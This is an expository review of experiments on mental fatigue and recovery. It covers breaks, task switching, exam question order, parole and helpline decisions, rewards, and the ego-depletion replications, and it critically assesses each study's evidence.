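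An important question for fatigue is whether hard use of one part of the brain produces local sleep there. In 2013 Ching-Sui Hung, Tononi and colleagues had people stay awake for at least 24 hours on two occasions, listening to audiobooks on one and driving in a simulator on the other. Theta rhythms increased everywhere, as expected from lost sleep, but they increased more in the areas each activity had used. Both time awake and the kind of work therefore affected theta.

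Thomas Andrillon and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who had slept normally showed sleep-like slow waves during a long, tedious attention task. These waves tended to come just before sluggish or impulsive responses, and before moments when people said their minds had wandered or gone blank. This is the best evidence that some lapses during ordinary work are the same kind of event as lapses from lack of sleep. But scalp recordings make it difficult to tell whether brain cells fell silent, and a bored person's brain may produce slow waves without having been overworked.

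If local sleep contributes to mental fatigue, it is unclear why waking rest helps. The silent brain areas may recover once the task stops using them, as long as the person has slept enough overall. Or the break may mainly restore the willingness to make an effort. Brain recordings before and after a short rest could help decide between these explanations, since slow waves should become less frequent if the first is right but need not change if the second is.

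### What only sleep restores

The PVT results show a person's condition at the start of a session separately from the decline that follows. Rest while awake can reverse the decline but has much less effect on the starting condition, which depends on how long the person has been awake, how much they have slept over the past week or more, and the time of day. Someone who has had five short nights and a restful morning can still be slow to respond to the first stimulus.

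Sleep seems to be needed for lapses in the first minutes of a test to become rarer, for the fastest responses to return to their usual speed, and for the decline within a session to become less steep. Belenky and colleagues found that after many short nights, these changes can take more than three nights of recovery sleep.

The claim about steepness is the least secure. Testing it properly would require rested and sleep-deprived people to do a long task, with or without a waking break, and then repeat the procedure after a full night's sleep. If the break removed the sleep-deprived group's decline but left its first responses slow, and the night's sleep then corrected those as well, waking rest and sleep would be restoring different things.

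## Recovery after short breaks and changes of task, 2011 to 2026

Most people who tire at work cannot sleep until the day is over, so they have to recover in short breaks. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras, psychologists at the University of Illinois, reported that people might not need to rest. Some of their volunteers kept up their performance for 50 minutes by switching twice, very briefly, to a second task.

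According to the University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, 84 people did a repetitive computer task in four groups.

| Group | What happened with the digits | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No digits | Declined |
| No-switch | Memorised four digits to respond to, but none appeared | Declined |
| Digit-ignored | Saw digits twice, with instructions to ignore them | Declined |
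| Switch | Memorised four digits and responded when digits appeared, twice | Stayed level |

Only the people who had to leave the main task briefly and act on a different instruction maintained their performance. The no-switch group declined despite keeping a second task in mind throughout, and the digit-ignored group declined despite seeing the same digits on the screen. Neither remembering another task nor seeing something new was enough to prevent the decline.

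Lleras compared the decline in performance to the way people stop noticing their clothes against their skin. He thought a goal fades when it stays in mind too long, and that dropping it briefly refreshes it. He also rejected the view, common for 40 or 50 years, that a vigilance task uses up a limited supply of attention. Responding to the digits gave people slightly more work, so it could not have refilled that supply.

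The experiment split 84 people into four groups of about 21, so it could have missed a moderate decline. It is better evidence that switching helped than that switching removed the decline entirely.

### Whether a switch is enough

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, defended a more specific version of the limited-resource idea, in which different kinds of mental work draw on partly different resources. If so, an interruption should help most when it does not use the resources that the main task uses, and a complete rest should help more than any other task. They had reported in 2012 that a brief interruption without a chance to rest did not prevent the decline. In 2014, with Ross, they found that a one-minute rest reversed the decline, though only early in the task, and that a brief change of goal did not reverse it.

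In experiments from 2015, students watched small ovals that flashed 50 times a minute. They pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. The task was hard enough that performance declined within minutes.

In the first experiment, 266 students watched ovals for just under two minutes. For the next minute and three-quarters they rested, looked for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds, or kept watching the ovals. Then they all watched the ovals again. Responses were slower than before this middle period by 18 milliseconds in the students who had rested, 33 in those who had looked for letters, and 70 in those who had kept watching the ovals. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the ovals apart, improved slightly after the rest but fell by about the same amount in the other two groups.

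The second experiment had 521 students, longer watches and two additional memory tasks, one with letters and one with the positions of dots. Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, which is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Reaction time before (ms) | Reaction time after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | 557 | 545 |
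| Memory for letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 558 | 562 |
| Watch for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | 551 | 576 |
| Memory for positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 545 | 563 |
| Same watch continued | 0.874 | 0.831 | 558 | 599 |

Helton and Russell predicted that rest would come first, memory for letters second, the other two tasks next in either order, and the unbroken watch last. The results matched this prediction on both measures. Two of the 120 possible orders of the five conditions fit the prediction, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a match by chance at 1.7%.

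The result is weaker than this suggests. Their first experiment had already put rest first and the unbroken watch last. That leaves six possible orders for the other three tasks, two of which fit the prediction, so a match would occur by chance a third of the time. The two measures also came from the same people, so the second match adds little evidence. The experiment does show clearly that rest worked better than every other activity. Lleras's theory does not predict this, since all three replacement tasks involved a change of goal.

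Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, got a different result with a similar design. One group did a visual watch without stopping, one rested midway, and one did a different, demanding visual task midway. Both the rest and the demanding task reduced the slowing of responses, and detection was equally accurate in all three groups. In a second experiment, people rated the interrupting task as harder and more frustrating than the watch, but found the watch more boring and said their minds wandered more during it.

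If both tasks drew on the same visual resources, the harder one should have made people worse, but the evidence that it helped comes only from reaction times. Among those who rested, the people who sped up most also tended to lose some accuracy, so part of the benefit of rest may have been a willingness to answer sooner. Helton and Russell's position task also impaired performance less than continuing the watch did. The two laboratories disagree mainly about whether a change of task helps as much as rest, and less about whether it helps at all.

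### How much performance returns, and for how long

Schumann and colleagues divide breaks into micro-breaks of under three minutes, short breaks of three to ten minutes, and long breaks of half an hour or more, mostly for meals. They argue that waiting is different from resting, because a person who has to stay ready for the task to resume has not detached from it. Helton and Russell make the same point about experiments in which people don't know when the break will end, so they showed participants a countdown.

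Their second experiment gives one point on a recovery curve. Average reaction times across all groups rose from 505 to 554 milliseconds over the first three and a half minutes. A rest of a minute and three-quarters then cut the resting group's average by 12 milliseconds, about a quarter of that increase. Sensitivity recovered to above its starting level, perhaps because fatigue had masked the effect of practice.

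In 2016 Lim and Kwok tested breaks of different lengths. Seventy-one people in Singapore listened to a tone every three seconds and clicked when it became quieter at the very end, which happened with a quarter of the tones. They worked for three 15-minute blocks, separated by breaks of one, five or ten minutes. Lim and Kwok fitted a straight line to each person's reaction times in each block and compared the end of one line with the start of the next.

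Reaction times dropped from 501 to 448 milliseconds over the first break and from 498 to 459 over the second. Ten-minute breaks restored more speed than one- or five-minute breaks, which did not reliably differ from each other. This agrees with McCormack's 1958 finding that longer interruptions help more.

The gains did not last, and people slowed down more steeply after a ten-minute break than after a one-minute break. By extending the fitted lines, Lim and Kwok estimated that people returned to their pre-break speed after 5.7 minutes of work following a one-minute break, 7.2 minutes following a five-minute break, and 5.2 minutes following a ten-minute break. These averages are rough. Individuals varied around them by 14 to 20 minutes, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several minutes between break lengths. The share of targets that people detected also fell from block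 to block despite the breaks.

Lim and Kwok suggested that people who have had a long break put in more effort than their recovery can support, and so decline faster afterwards. A simpler explanation is that everyone drifts towards the same tired level wherever they start. Suppose that level is a reaction time of 500 milliseconds and that each minute of work closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Someone who comes back from a break at 440 slows by 12 milliseconds in the first minute, and someone who comes back at 470 slows by only 6. The person with the better start declines more steeply even without overexertion. Because the gap halves about every three minutes, a break that restores twice as much speed delays the return to any given reaction time by only about three minutes.

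This would also explain why people in Lim and Kwok's experiment slowed most steeply in the first block, when they were freshest. But the experiment had no group that worked without breaks, so it cannot show how much the breaks helped.

Even a 15-minute break may not help people for long. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022), people either rested or exercised for 15 minutes midway through a session. Both groups responded faster straight afterwards, but by the end of the session the rest group no longer showed a reliable benefit.

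Together, the experiments give a rough curve for recovery in the first minutes after work stops. About a quarter of the lost speed returned in under two minutes in Helton and Russell's study. More than half of the loss returned in five to ten minutes in the Japanese experiments of the 1930s, and about 80% in 15 minutes in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. These figures suggest that recovery is fast at first and then levels off. But participants had worked on different tasks, for anything from a few minutes to much longer, so the three figures can't be treated as points on one person's recovery curve.

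Different abilities may also recover at different speeds. O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard people could push against a fixed device with the lower leg. The force fell from 377 to 340 newtons after the Stroop task and had risen only to 353 after the 15 minutes, about a third of the way back. The figure is uncertain because the study had twelve participants, but it suggests that other abilities may still be impaired when reaction time has recovered.

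The meta-analysis *Give me a break!* (2022) concluded that short breaks did not seem to improve later performance on mentally demanding tasks. It proposed that a break of less than ten minutes can restore people's energy without fully restoring what a demanding task requires. The same result could occur if performance improves after a break but soon declines again. A gain that disappears within five to seven minutes would barely affect an average taken over the next half-hour.

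Schumann and colleagues had decided against pooling experiments in this way. They thought an average effect would hide the differences in tasks, timing and measurement that a theory of breaks has to explain. They particularly distrusted vigilance tasks for studying breaks, because people give so few responses per minute that the scores are unreliable. They preferred tests in which people work continuously at their own speed, much as Kraepelin's subjects did.

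### One long break or several short ones

If the benefit of a break fades quickly, several short breaks should work better than one long one. Sharpe, Trotter and Hale (2025), in *Sustaining student concentration*, tested this with 253 psychology students in 90-minute seminars. Some seminars had the usual ten-minute break after 45 minutes, while others had a 90-second break every ten minutes, in which students could chat, stretch or close their eyes. Each seminar group had both arrangements in different weeks.

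At the end of each seminar, students took a quiz with one question for each of the twelve slides. They answered 65.1% correctly in seminars with short breaks and 56.4% in those with a single break. The scores for individual slides show a relapse like the one in the laboratory. In seminars with a single break, 39.6% of students answered correctly about the last slide before the break, 71.2% about the first slide after it, and 54.8% about the next slide. With short breaks, scores did not slump in the middle of the seminar, but they still fell from 81.3% for the first slide to 55.6% for the last.

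However, the quiz measured what students remembered at the end, not how well they were paying attention at the time. People tend to remember the beginning of a sequence best, and a ten-minute break creates a second beginning, so the jump after the break could come from memory even if attention had not changed. The students had also learned about the supposed benefits of regular breaks in the first week, and they knew at the start of each seminar whether it would have them. The study is good evidence that spreading out breaks can improve learning in a class, but weak evidence about how attention recovers.

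It is also hard to tell how many minutes the gain after the single break lasted. The researchers say that each slide took about ten minutes, but twelve such slides would not fit into 90 minutes along with a quiz and breaks.

### What people do during a break

Taking a break seems to matter more than what people do during it. Rees, Wiggins and colleagues, in *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, compared five kinds of break with no break in a simulated train-control task. According to a summary from Florida Tech, the breaks lasted five minutes and included silence, rest, music videos and free choice. Every group that had a break did better in the second 20 minutes than the group that had none, and the kind of break made no reliable difference.

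O'Brien and colleagues found much the same for gentle cycling, guided meditation and sitting quietly. The fall in felt mental fatigue differed by 5.7 points out of 100 between cycling and meditation, with an uncertainty range from about 7 points in one direction to 18 in the other, so a useful advantage for one of them remains possible. One small difference within the groups was that people still felt physically more tired than at the start after cycling, but not after meditating or sitting.

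Many psychologists expect breaks in nature to be especially restorative. Jagacinski (2026), in *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*, describes Attention Restoration Theory, according to which natural scenes hold people's interest without effort and so let deliberate attention rest. In several experiments, people performed better after walking through an arboretum than after walking through a city. Jagacinski also proposes that attention samples the surroundings several times a second and that wide, slow-moving scenes lower this rate, but he offers no new data to support this.

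In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a break of nearly six minutes spent looking at photographs did not restore sensitivity, and it made no reliable difference whether the photographs showed natural or urban scenes. Pictures of nature may be too weak a substitute for a walk, and looking at pictures chosen by an experimenter may not have felt like a break.

### Habituation and the novelty test

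A break gives people time to rest, something new to attend to, and a fresh start on the task's goal, any of which could explain why performance improves. Separating these explanations depends on distinguishing fatigue from habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus.

Someone who jumps when a door slams will hardly react to the twentieth slam. This could be because their muscles are tired or because they have habituated to the noise. Playing a different sound, such as breaking glass, and then slamming the door again can help distinguish the two. If the person jumps at the slam again, their muscles were not too tired to respond, because tired muscles would need time to recover regardless of the sounds in between. Waiting an hour before the next slam would not distinguish them, since both tired muscles and habituated responses recover with time.

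Researchers call this return of the old response dishabituation, and Rankin and colleagues included it in their 2009 list of the features of habituation. Dishabituation is judged by the response to the original stimulus, because a response to the new one, such as jumping at the breaking glass, shows only that the stimulus was new.

The test is less conclusive for mental work than for jumping, because a surprise can also make a tired person try harder for a while, as the telephone call did for the men at Mackworth's clock. A sudden improvement therefore does not rule out fatigue, but it is stronger evidence against fatigue when the new event is mild and the improvement lasts.

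In Ariga and Lleras's experiment, digits appeared during the task as a mild interruption. People who responded to the digits kept up their performance, but those who saw and ignored them declined, so a new stimulus was not enough by itself to prevent the decline. If people had habituated to anything, it was the goal of the task rather than the stimuli on the screen.

*Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* (LeDrew, Safati and Smilek, 2026) tested a more dramatic form of novelty. In the study, 164 students pressed a key in time with a cube that swelled every 1.3 seconds, and the researchers measured how much the timing varied. Halfway through, after about 11 minutes, some students switched between a monitor and a virtual-reality headset, in either direction, while others switched to a second device of the same kind. Everyone waited at least a minute before resuming the same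 task.

Students who changed to a different kind of device reported a 22-point drop in mind wandering on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points for the others. Their timing improved no more than the others' did. In the researchers' model, timing became about a quarter steadier after the one-minute pause whether or not the device changed. A new setting can therefore make people feel more engaged without making them perform better, and the pause may account for the improvement in timing.

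The direction of the change did matter, because the headset made the task harder. Moving from the headset to the monitor cut the variability by about 45%, but moving the other way cut it by only about 4%. Testing only the first group would have shown a large benefit from switching devices. The relief from mind-wandering was also temporary. According to the fitted lines, students who switched devices returned to their earlier level of mind-wandering within about six to eight minutes, close to the time that Lim and Kwok estimated for the relapse in speed.

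The main findings fit the three explanations as follows.

| Finding | Rest | Novelty | Renewed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes restores more speed than one | Fits | Hard to explain | Hard to explain |
| Responding to two sets of digits prevents a decline | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Seeing digits and ignoring them does not help | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Rest helps more than other tasks do | Fits | Hard to explain | Hard to explain |
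| A harder task in the middle reduces slowing | Fits only if it uses other resources | Fits | Fits |
| A new device does not improve timing | Fits | Does not fit | Fits, since the goal is the same |

Novelty explains the findings least well. Rest explains most of them, and a renewed goal explains the main one that rest cannot, although that finding comes from the 2011 experiment that Helton and Russell dispute. Schumann and colleagues distinguish resource models of rest, in which a break replenishes a resource, from satiation models, in which it relieves a growing dislike of the task. A longer break could do either, so the advantage of a ten-minute break over a one-minute break does not show that a resource was running low.

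Rest and a change of goal may also work through different mechanisms. *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) reports an experiment in which 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which appeared about one time in seven. Halfway through the half-hour session, one group watched a three-minute film of landscapes, one did a Stroop task, and one continued without a break. Accuracy fell in the group that continued but held up in the other two. Neither kind of break prevented mind-wandering from increasing over the session.

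Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence about each digit until there is enough to decide. The model estimates how quickly the evidence builds up and how much the person requires. In the group that carried on, evidence for holding back at a 3 built up more slowly in the second half. After the film, it built up about as fast as before. After the Stroop task, it also built up more slowly, but people compensated by requiring more evidence before deciding.

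The groups had only 13 to 17 people each, and the greater caution after the Stroop task did not differ reliably from the change in the group that carried on. If the pattern is real, though, rest preserved people's ability to tell the digits apart, while switching tasks made them respond more cautiously, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

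## Hours of real work, rewards and carry-over to other tasks, 2006 to 2026

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, students pressed a key for half an hour, and little depended on how well they did, as in most experiments on breaks. When scores fall in such a task, people may have lost some ability or may be trying less hard, a distinction Thorndike made a century ago. Performance matters more in exams, court hearings and nursing shifts, so a decline there is less likely to come from indifference. But researchers have much less control over what else changes during a real working day.

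### Exams with shuffled questions

Scores often fall towards the end of an exam because the hardest questions come last. Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by giving people the same questions in different orders. Suppose pupils are randomly given booklets in which a question comes either third or twentieth. The two groups should be equally able on average, so if 60% answer correctly when the question comes third and 52% when it comes twentieth, neither the question nor the pupils can explain the gap. Averaging such gaps over all the questions gives a decline that does not depend on difficulty. Unanswered questions are also more common at the end when time is short, so researchers have to check that nearly everyone finished.

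Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, applied this method to two international school tests, TIMSS for fourth-graders and PISA for 15-year-olds. In both, pupils were more likely to get a question wrong when it came later. Performance fell by 9% in the poorer countries that took TIMSS and by 25% among poorer pupils in PISA. Richer pupils declined less, but the two groups started at very different levels, so their declines are hard to compare.

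The researchers then wrote their own tests for 1,636 children in six private primary schools around Lucknow, India. Most came from low-income families. The tests lasted 12 to 30 minutes.

| Test | What the children did | Fall in correct answers, first fifth to last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Solved written problems | 18 percentage points |
| Listening | Heard short stories and answered simple questions about them | 6 percentage points |
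| Reasoning | Found the missing piece of a pattern | 3 percentage points |

On average, a child was 12% less likely to get a question right in the last fifth of a test than in the first. The listening test gives the clearest evidence because a recording set the pace, so no child could run out of time. The steep fall in maths is harder to interpret because children had to write their own answers and could leave questions blank, but the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only attempted questions.

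The main experiment tested whether children could learn to concentrate for longer. In sessions of about 20 minutes, one to three times a week from August to January, some children solved maths problems on a tablet, others did mazes and shape puzzles, and the rest had an ordinary study period in which they did little. The practice totalled 10 to 20 hours. The children who had practised did no better than the others at the start of a test, but they answered 1.3 percentage points more of the questions correctly in the second half.

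Brown and colleagues describe this as 22% less decline. Their second calculation, which uses the whole test and compares each child with the decline expected from earlier scores, gives a 9% reduction. The gain is small on either figure, but it was still there three to five months later. Puzzles worked as well as maths, so the children had not simply learned material that came up in the tests. They may have become better at sustaining attention or learned to put up with tedium.

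The Indian tests had no real consequences, so some children may not have cared about them. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, studied the exam that Brazilian universities use for admission, which gives candidates a strong reason to keep trying. Candidates saw the questions in different orders, and they were about seven percentage points less likely to answer a given question correctly at the end of the day than at the beginning. This was a large drop, since they got about a third of the questions right overall.

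However, longer exams do not always lower scores. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year students sat 3.5-, 4.5- and 5.5-hour versions of the SAT, an American university admissions test. They felt more tired in the longer sessions, yet scored higher on average than in the short one. In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students sat extra-long course exams. On two of the exams they did equally well on the first 50 questions and the second 50, and on another they improved from 74% to 79%.

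An average score for a whole exam can hide a decline near the end, and the later questions on the course exams may have been easier. These results are therefore weaker evidence than those from exams with shuffled questions. They still show that students can feel much more tired without doing worse overall.

In *Model of Cognitive Dynamics Predicts Performance on Standardized Tests*, Hodas and colleagues (2018) found that people practising exam questions at home through an online service became less accurate as a session went on and did better again after a long break. But the users chose when to stop and return. Those who came back after a long break may have been unusually keen that day, so the improvement may not all be due to rest.

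### The school day and the working day

Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, measured how test scores changed over the school day, using the results of all children in Danish state schools over four school years. The class timetable and the availability of computers determined when each class took a test, so strong and weak pupils should have been spread fairly evenly over the day. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation.

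These effects are tiny. On an IQ scale (standard deviation 15), a child tested five hours later would lose about two-thirds of a point, and a break would restore a quarter of a point. Researchers could measure these differences only because they had data on every child in the system. Thorndike's comparison of children tested early and late in the school day would have missed them.

Fatigue may not be the cause of the Danish children's decline. A child at two in the afternoon has also been awake longer and may be hungry, and a school break usually includes a snack. If fatigue is the cause, little of it builds up over a normal day. The Indian children's performance fell far more in under half an hour of unbroken work than the Danish children's did over several hours that included play and changes of subject.

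Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, who wrote the Danish study with two colleagues, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her co-author Hans Henrik Sievertsen writes that he was the only one of the three with access to the Danish records. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators explain who handled the data in their joint papers.

Adults at work also make more mistakes as the day goes on. Brown and colleagues describe full-time data-entry workers, paid only for correct entries, whose error rate rose by about 12% between ten in the morning and four in the afternoon. The researchers estimate that raising the rate of pay by 2.4% at the end of the day would offset the decline in output. They assume that a 1% rise in pay increases output by 0.33%, which implies that the workers were losing less than 1% of their output. A 12% rise in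 errors can reduce output this little because most entries are correct at any time of day.

### Parole hearings

Researchers usually cannot mark a judge's decision as right or wrong, so they look for a drift towards the easiest choice as the day goes on, which they call decision fatigue. The best-known study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on prisoners' parole requests. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the meal.

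Danziger and colleagues thought refusing was the easier choice because it left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings also took longer than refusals (7.4 minutes on average against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). A judge worn out by a run of cases might therefore refuse more often.

This explanation works only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was. Cases came up in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. The judge decided when to take a break but did not know which cases came next. Prisoners heard early and late in a session had committed similarly serious crimes and served similar terms.

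Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. This could explain much of the fall in success rates, but not a fall to almost zero, since even prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time.

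Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the time cases take can also make the share of favourable rulings fall. If an hour-long session has time for eleven refused requests but only eight granted ones, a ninth, tenth or eleventh case can occur only in sessions with enough refusals to leave time for it. The share of favourable rulings therefore drops at these later positions, even if the judge is as fresh as at the start. The drop is larger if the judge avoids starting a case that looks long just before a meal.

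Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that psychologists should dismiss the parole finding because no psychological process could produce such a large effect. The implausible size is a good reason to look for another cause, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Jonathan Levav, one of the original researchers, later found a similar but weaker pattern in a study with two other colleagues. Judges may therefore become slightly harsher within a morning, but the parole data are poor evidence that they become much harsher.

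### Nurses on the telephone

Nurses on a medical helpline make similar decisions repeatedly and do not choose their callers. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on the Scottish helpline. The most conservative decision was to refer the caller to another health professional the same day. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023), the odds of this decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. Over ten calls, that would raise the chance of referring a borderline caller from 50% to about 63%. The number of calls since the start of the shift made no reliable difference, which suggests that breaks reversed the effect.

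The largest test of decision fatigue, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no such effect. The researchers studied the Swedish national helpline, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They used 203,100 older calls to work out how best to look for fatigue, then fixed their predictions and methods. A journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. This kept them from choosing, after seeing the new data, which change in behaviour to call fatigue, as earlier researchers often could.

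Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They tested both predictions in two parts of the data.

The first comparison covered the early afternoon, when nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses who had just arrived took calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had been at work for six and a half hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for about half an hour and had taken four. In about 9,600 calls, the morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher, with an uncertainty range from about zero to 0.15. The morning nurses also chose their usual rating about as often as the afternoon nurses did.

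The second comparison covered busy stretches in which a nurse took at least five calls before a break and five after it. The nurses' ratings were slightly lower before the break than after it, the opposite of what Allan and colleagues' result would suggest.

Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This ratio overstates the evidence for no effect, because their statistical model of a fatigue effect allowed for shifts of ten points or more on a scale that runs from 0 to 4, and so gave little probability to small effects. If one assumes instead that fatigue would shift ratings by a few tenths of a point at most, the afternoon result for urgency does not clearly favour either hypothesis.

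The size of the differences is better evidence. Two members of the team had earlier reported that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled about 40% of patients for an operation at the start of a half-day shift and only 20% at the end. The researchers designed the Swedish study to detect an effect half that size. Its results are hard to reconcile with an effect that large, though a much smaller one remains possible. The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady when they were tired. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt or checked whether their ratings were correct.

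The same data could easily have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. Nurses rated 14.8% of calls as needing immediate care at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring at midnight may well be sicker than those who ring in the morning, and their local clinic is closed, so the rise doesn't show that nurses become more cautious as they tire. Many earlier studies, including several on how often doctors prescribe antibiotics or painkillers, relied on the time of day as a sign of fatigue.

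### Offering a reward

Researchers can test for withheld effort more directly by motivating people to do well. Brown and colleagues let children in some classes in their Indian schools choose a prize according to their score, from stickers up to toys they really wanted. The prizes raised scores from the first questions, by 13 to 16 percentage points depending on the calculation, so children without prizes had evidently not been doing their best even when fresh.

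But the prizes did not make the decline any less steep. The gain from them was smallest at the end of the test, at about six points. If scores fell only because children tried less and less, the gain should have been largest then, when there was the most effort to win back. The rewarded children may have worked so hard at first that they tired sooner. The evidence is also thin, because whole year groups in six schools either had prizes or did not, which left few groups to compare.

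In 2016 Michael Esterman and colleagues compared two kinds of reward in a demanding ten-minute attention task. Volunteers began with $18. In one version, they lost a little money for every mistake, and their performance declined as usual. In the other, they would lose the whole sum if they responded wrongly to one particular target near the end, and their performance declined less. The threat of one large loss may have worked better because it lasted until the end, whereas small, steady penalties leave less money at stake as the task goes on.

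Neither experiment tested people who were already tired when they learned of the reward. In 2006 Maarten Boksem, Theo Meijman and Monicque Lorist had people work for two hours without a break on a task that required watching for their own errors, and performance got worse. The researchers then offered money for good performance in the last stretch. Some people became more accurate and others became faster. If lack of effort alone had caused the decline, one would expect people to regain both speed and accuracy. Some may only have traded speed for accuracy, or the reverse.

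Jesper Hopstaken and colleagues got a clearer recovery in 2015. Their volunteers did an n-back memory task for two hours. Over time they became less accurate, and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, shrank. The researchers then told them that good performance would let them finish sooner, and both accuracy and pupil size rose again without any rest. The volunteers now also knew that the end might be near, so some of the recovery may have been an end spurt. Two hours of work had not destroyed their ability to do the task, but the result does not show how long they could have kept up the improvement.

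In the same year, Mónika Gergelyfi and colleagues reported a study in which volunteers solved Sudoku puzzles for two hours and took a memory test at intervals, for different amounts of money. The volunteers felt more tired and did worse on the memory test as the session went on, and larger sums did not make up for the decline. Their brain activity, pupil size and sweating responded to the money as strongly at the end as at the start. They seem to have wanted the money just as much, so lower motivation is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

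| Reward | When people learned of it | What happened to the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for high scores | Before a test of up to 30 minutes | Higher scores from the start, no less decline |
| Small loss for each error | Before a 10-minute task | Usual decline |
| One large loss for a late error | Before a 10-minute task | Smaller decline |
| Money for good performance | After two hours | People regained speed or accuracy |
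| The chance to finish sooner | After two hours | Performance improved |
| Larger or smaller sums on a memory test | Throughout a two-hour session | No recovery |

The experiments do not support any single figure for how much of a decline is due to withheld effort. Rewards late in a session often restore part of the lost performance, and occasionally most of it, as when Mackworth telephoned the men during his clock test, but the gain can soon fade. The remaining decline is either a real loss of ability or a growing reluctance that takes ever larger rewards to overcome. A good test would give the same reward to rested and tired people. If both groups then did equally well, the tired group would have lost only willingness.

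Theorists disagree about why rewards work, and most of these results fit both the resource theories and the compensatory control model that Borghetti and colleagues describe.

### Carry-over to a different task

People who are merely sick of a task should do well as soon as they switch to another, while people who have lost some general ability should do worse on the new task too. The results are mixed, as they were when Arai tested her memory for German words after a day of multiplication. Gergelyfi and colleagues' volunteers did worse on the memory test after working on Sudoku, but they were no slower on a simple reaction test, although they responded faster on it when money was at stake. Barbosa and colleagues' volleyball players reacted more slowly on a different task after the Stroop task.

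How long the first task lasts may matter as much as what it involves. The best-known claim about carry-over concerns tasks of only a few minutes. In 1998 the American psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues left hungry students in a room with freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes, and allowed some of them to eat only the radishes. The students then tried to solve puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had resisted the biscuits gave up after about eight minutes, while those who had eaten biscuits or seen no food kept going for about twenty.

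Baumeister and colleagues concluded that all acts of self-control draw on one limited store, and they called the depletion of this store ego depletion. The idea spread widely, and Danziger and colleagues used it to explain the behaviour of the parole judges. In 2010 a meta-analysis of nearly 200 experiments put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But researchers tend to publish experiments that find an effect, and when small experiments find one by chance, it looks large. The average of published results can therefore be high even if the true effect is close to zero.

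In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated a test in 23 laboratories, which all followed the same plan and agreed to report their results whatever they were. The 2,141 participants first watched words appear on a screen. Half pressed a key for any word that contained the letter e. The others did the same but had to hold back if another vowel was close to the e, which takes more self-control. Everyone then did a second task that required ignoring misleading information. The group with the harder first task found it more tiring but did practically no worse on the second, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.07 to 0.15).

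Baumeister objected that the letter task was a poor way to use up self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the original theory, then led a second project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Each laboratory chose one of two procedures that supporters of the theory considered suitable. The effect was 0.06, again not reliably different from zero. A third project, which Junhua Dang and colleagues published in 2021, had people in 12 laboratories do a Stroop task and then a test of eye movements. It did find an effect, of about 0.10.

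If ego depletion exists, it is perhaps a sixth as large as the published experiments suggested. This is strong evidence against a few minutes of self-control noticeably impairing people on the next task. None of these projects made people work for long, so they provide only weak evidence about hours of work. In the project Vohs led, the effect seemed larger in people who said the first task had tired them, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards.

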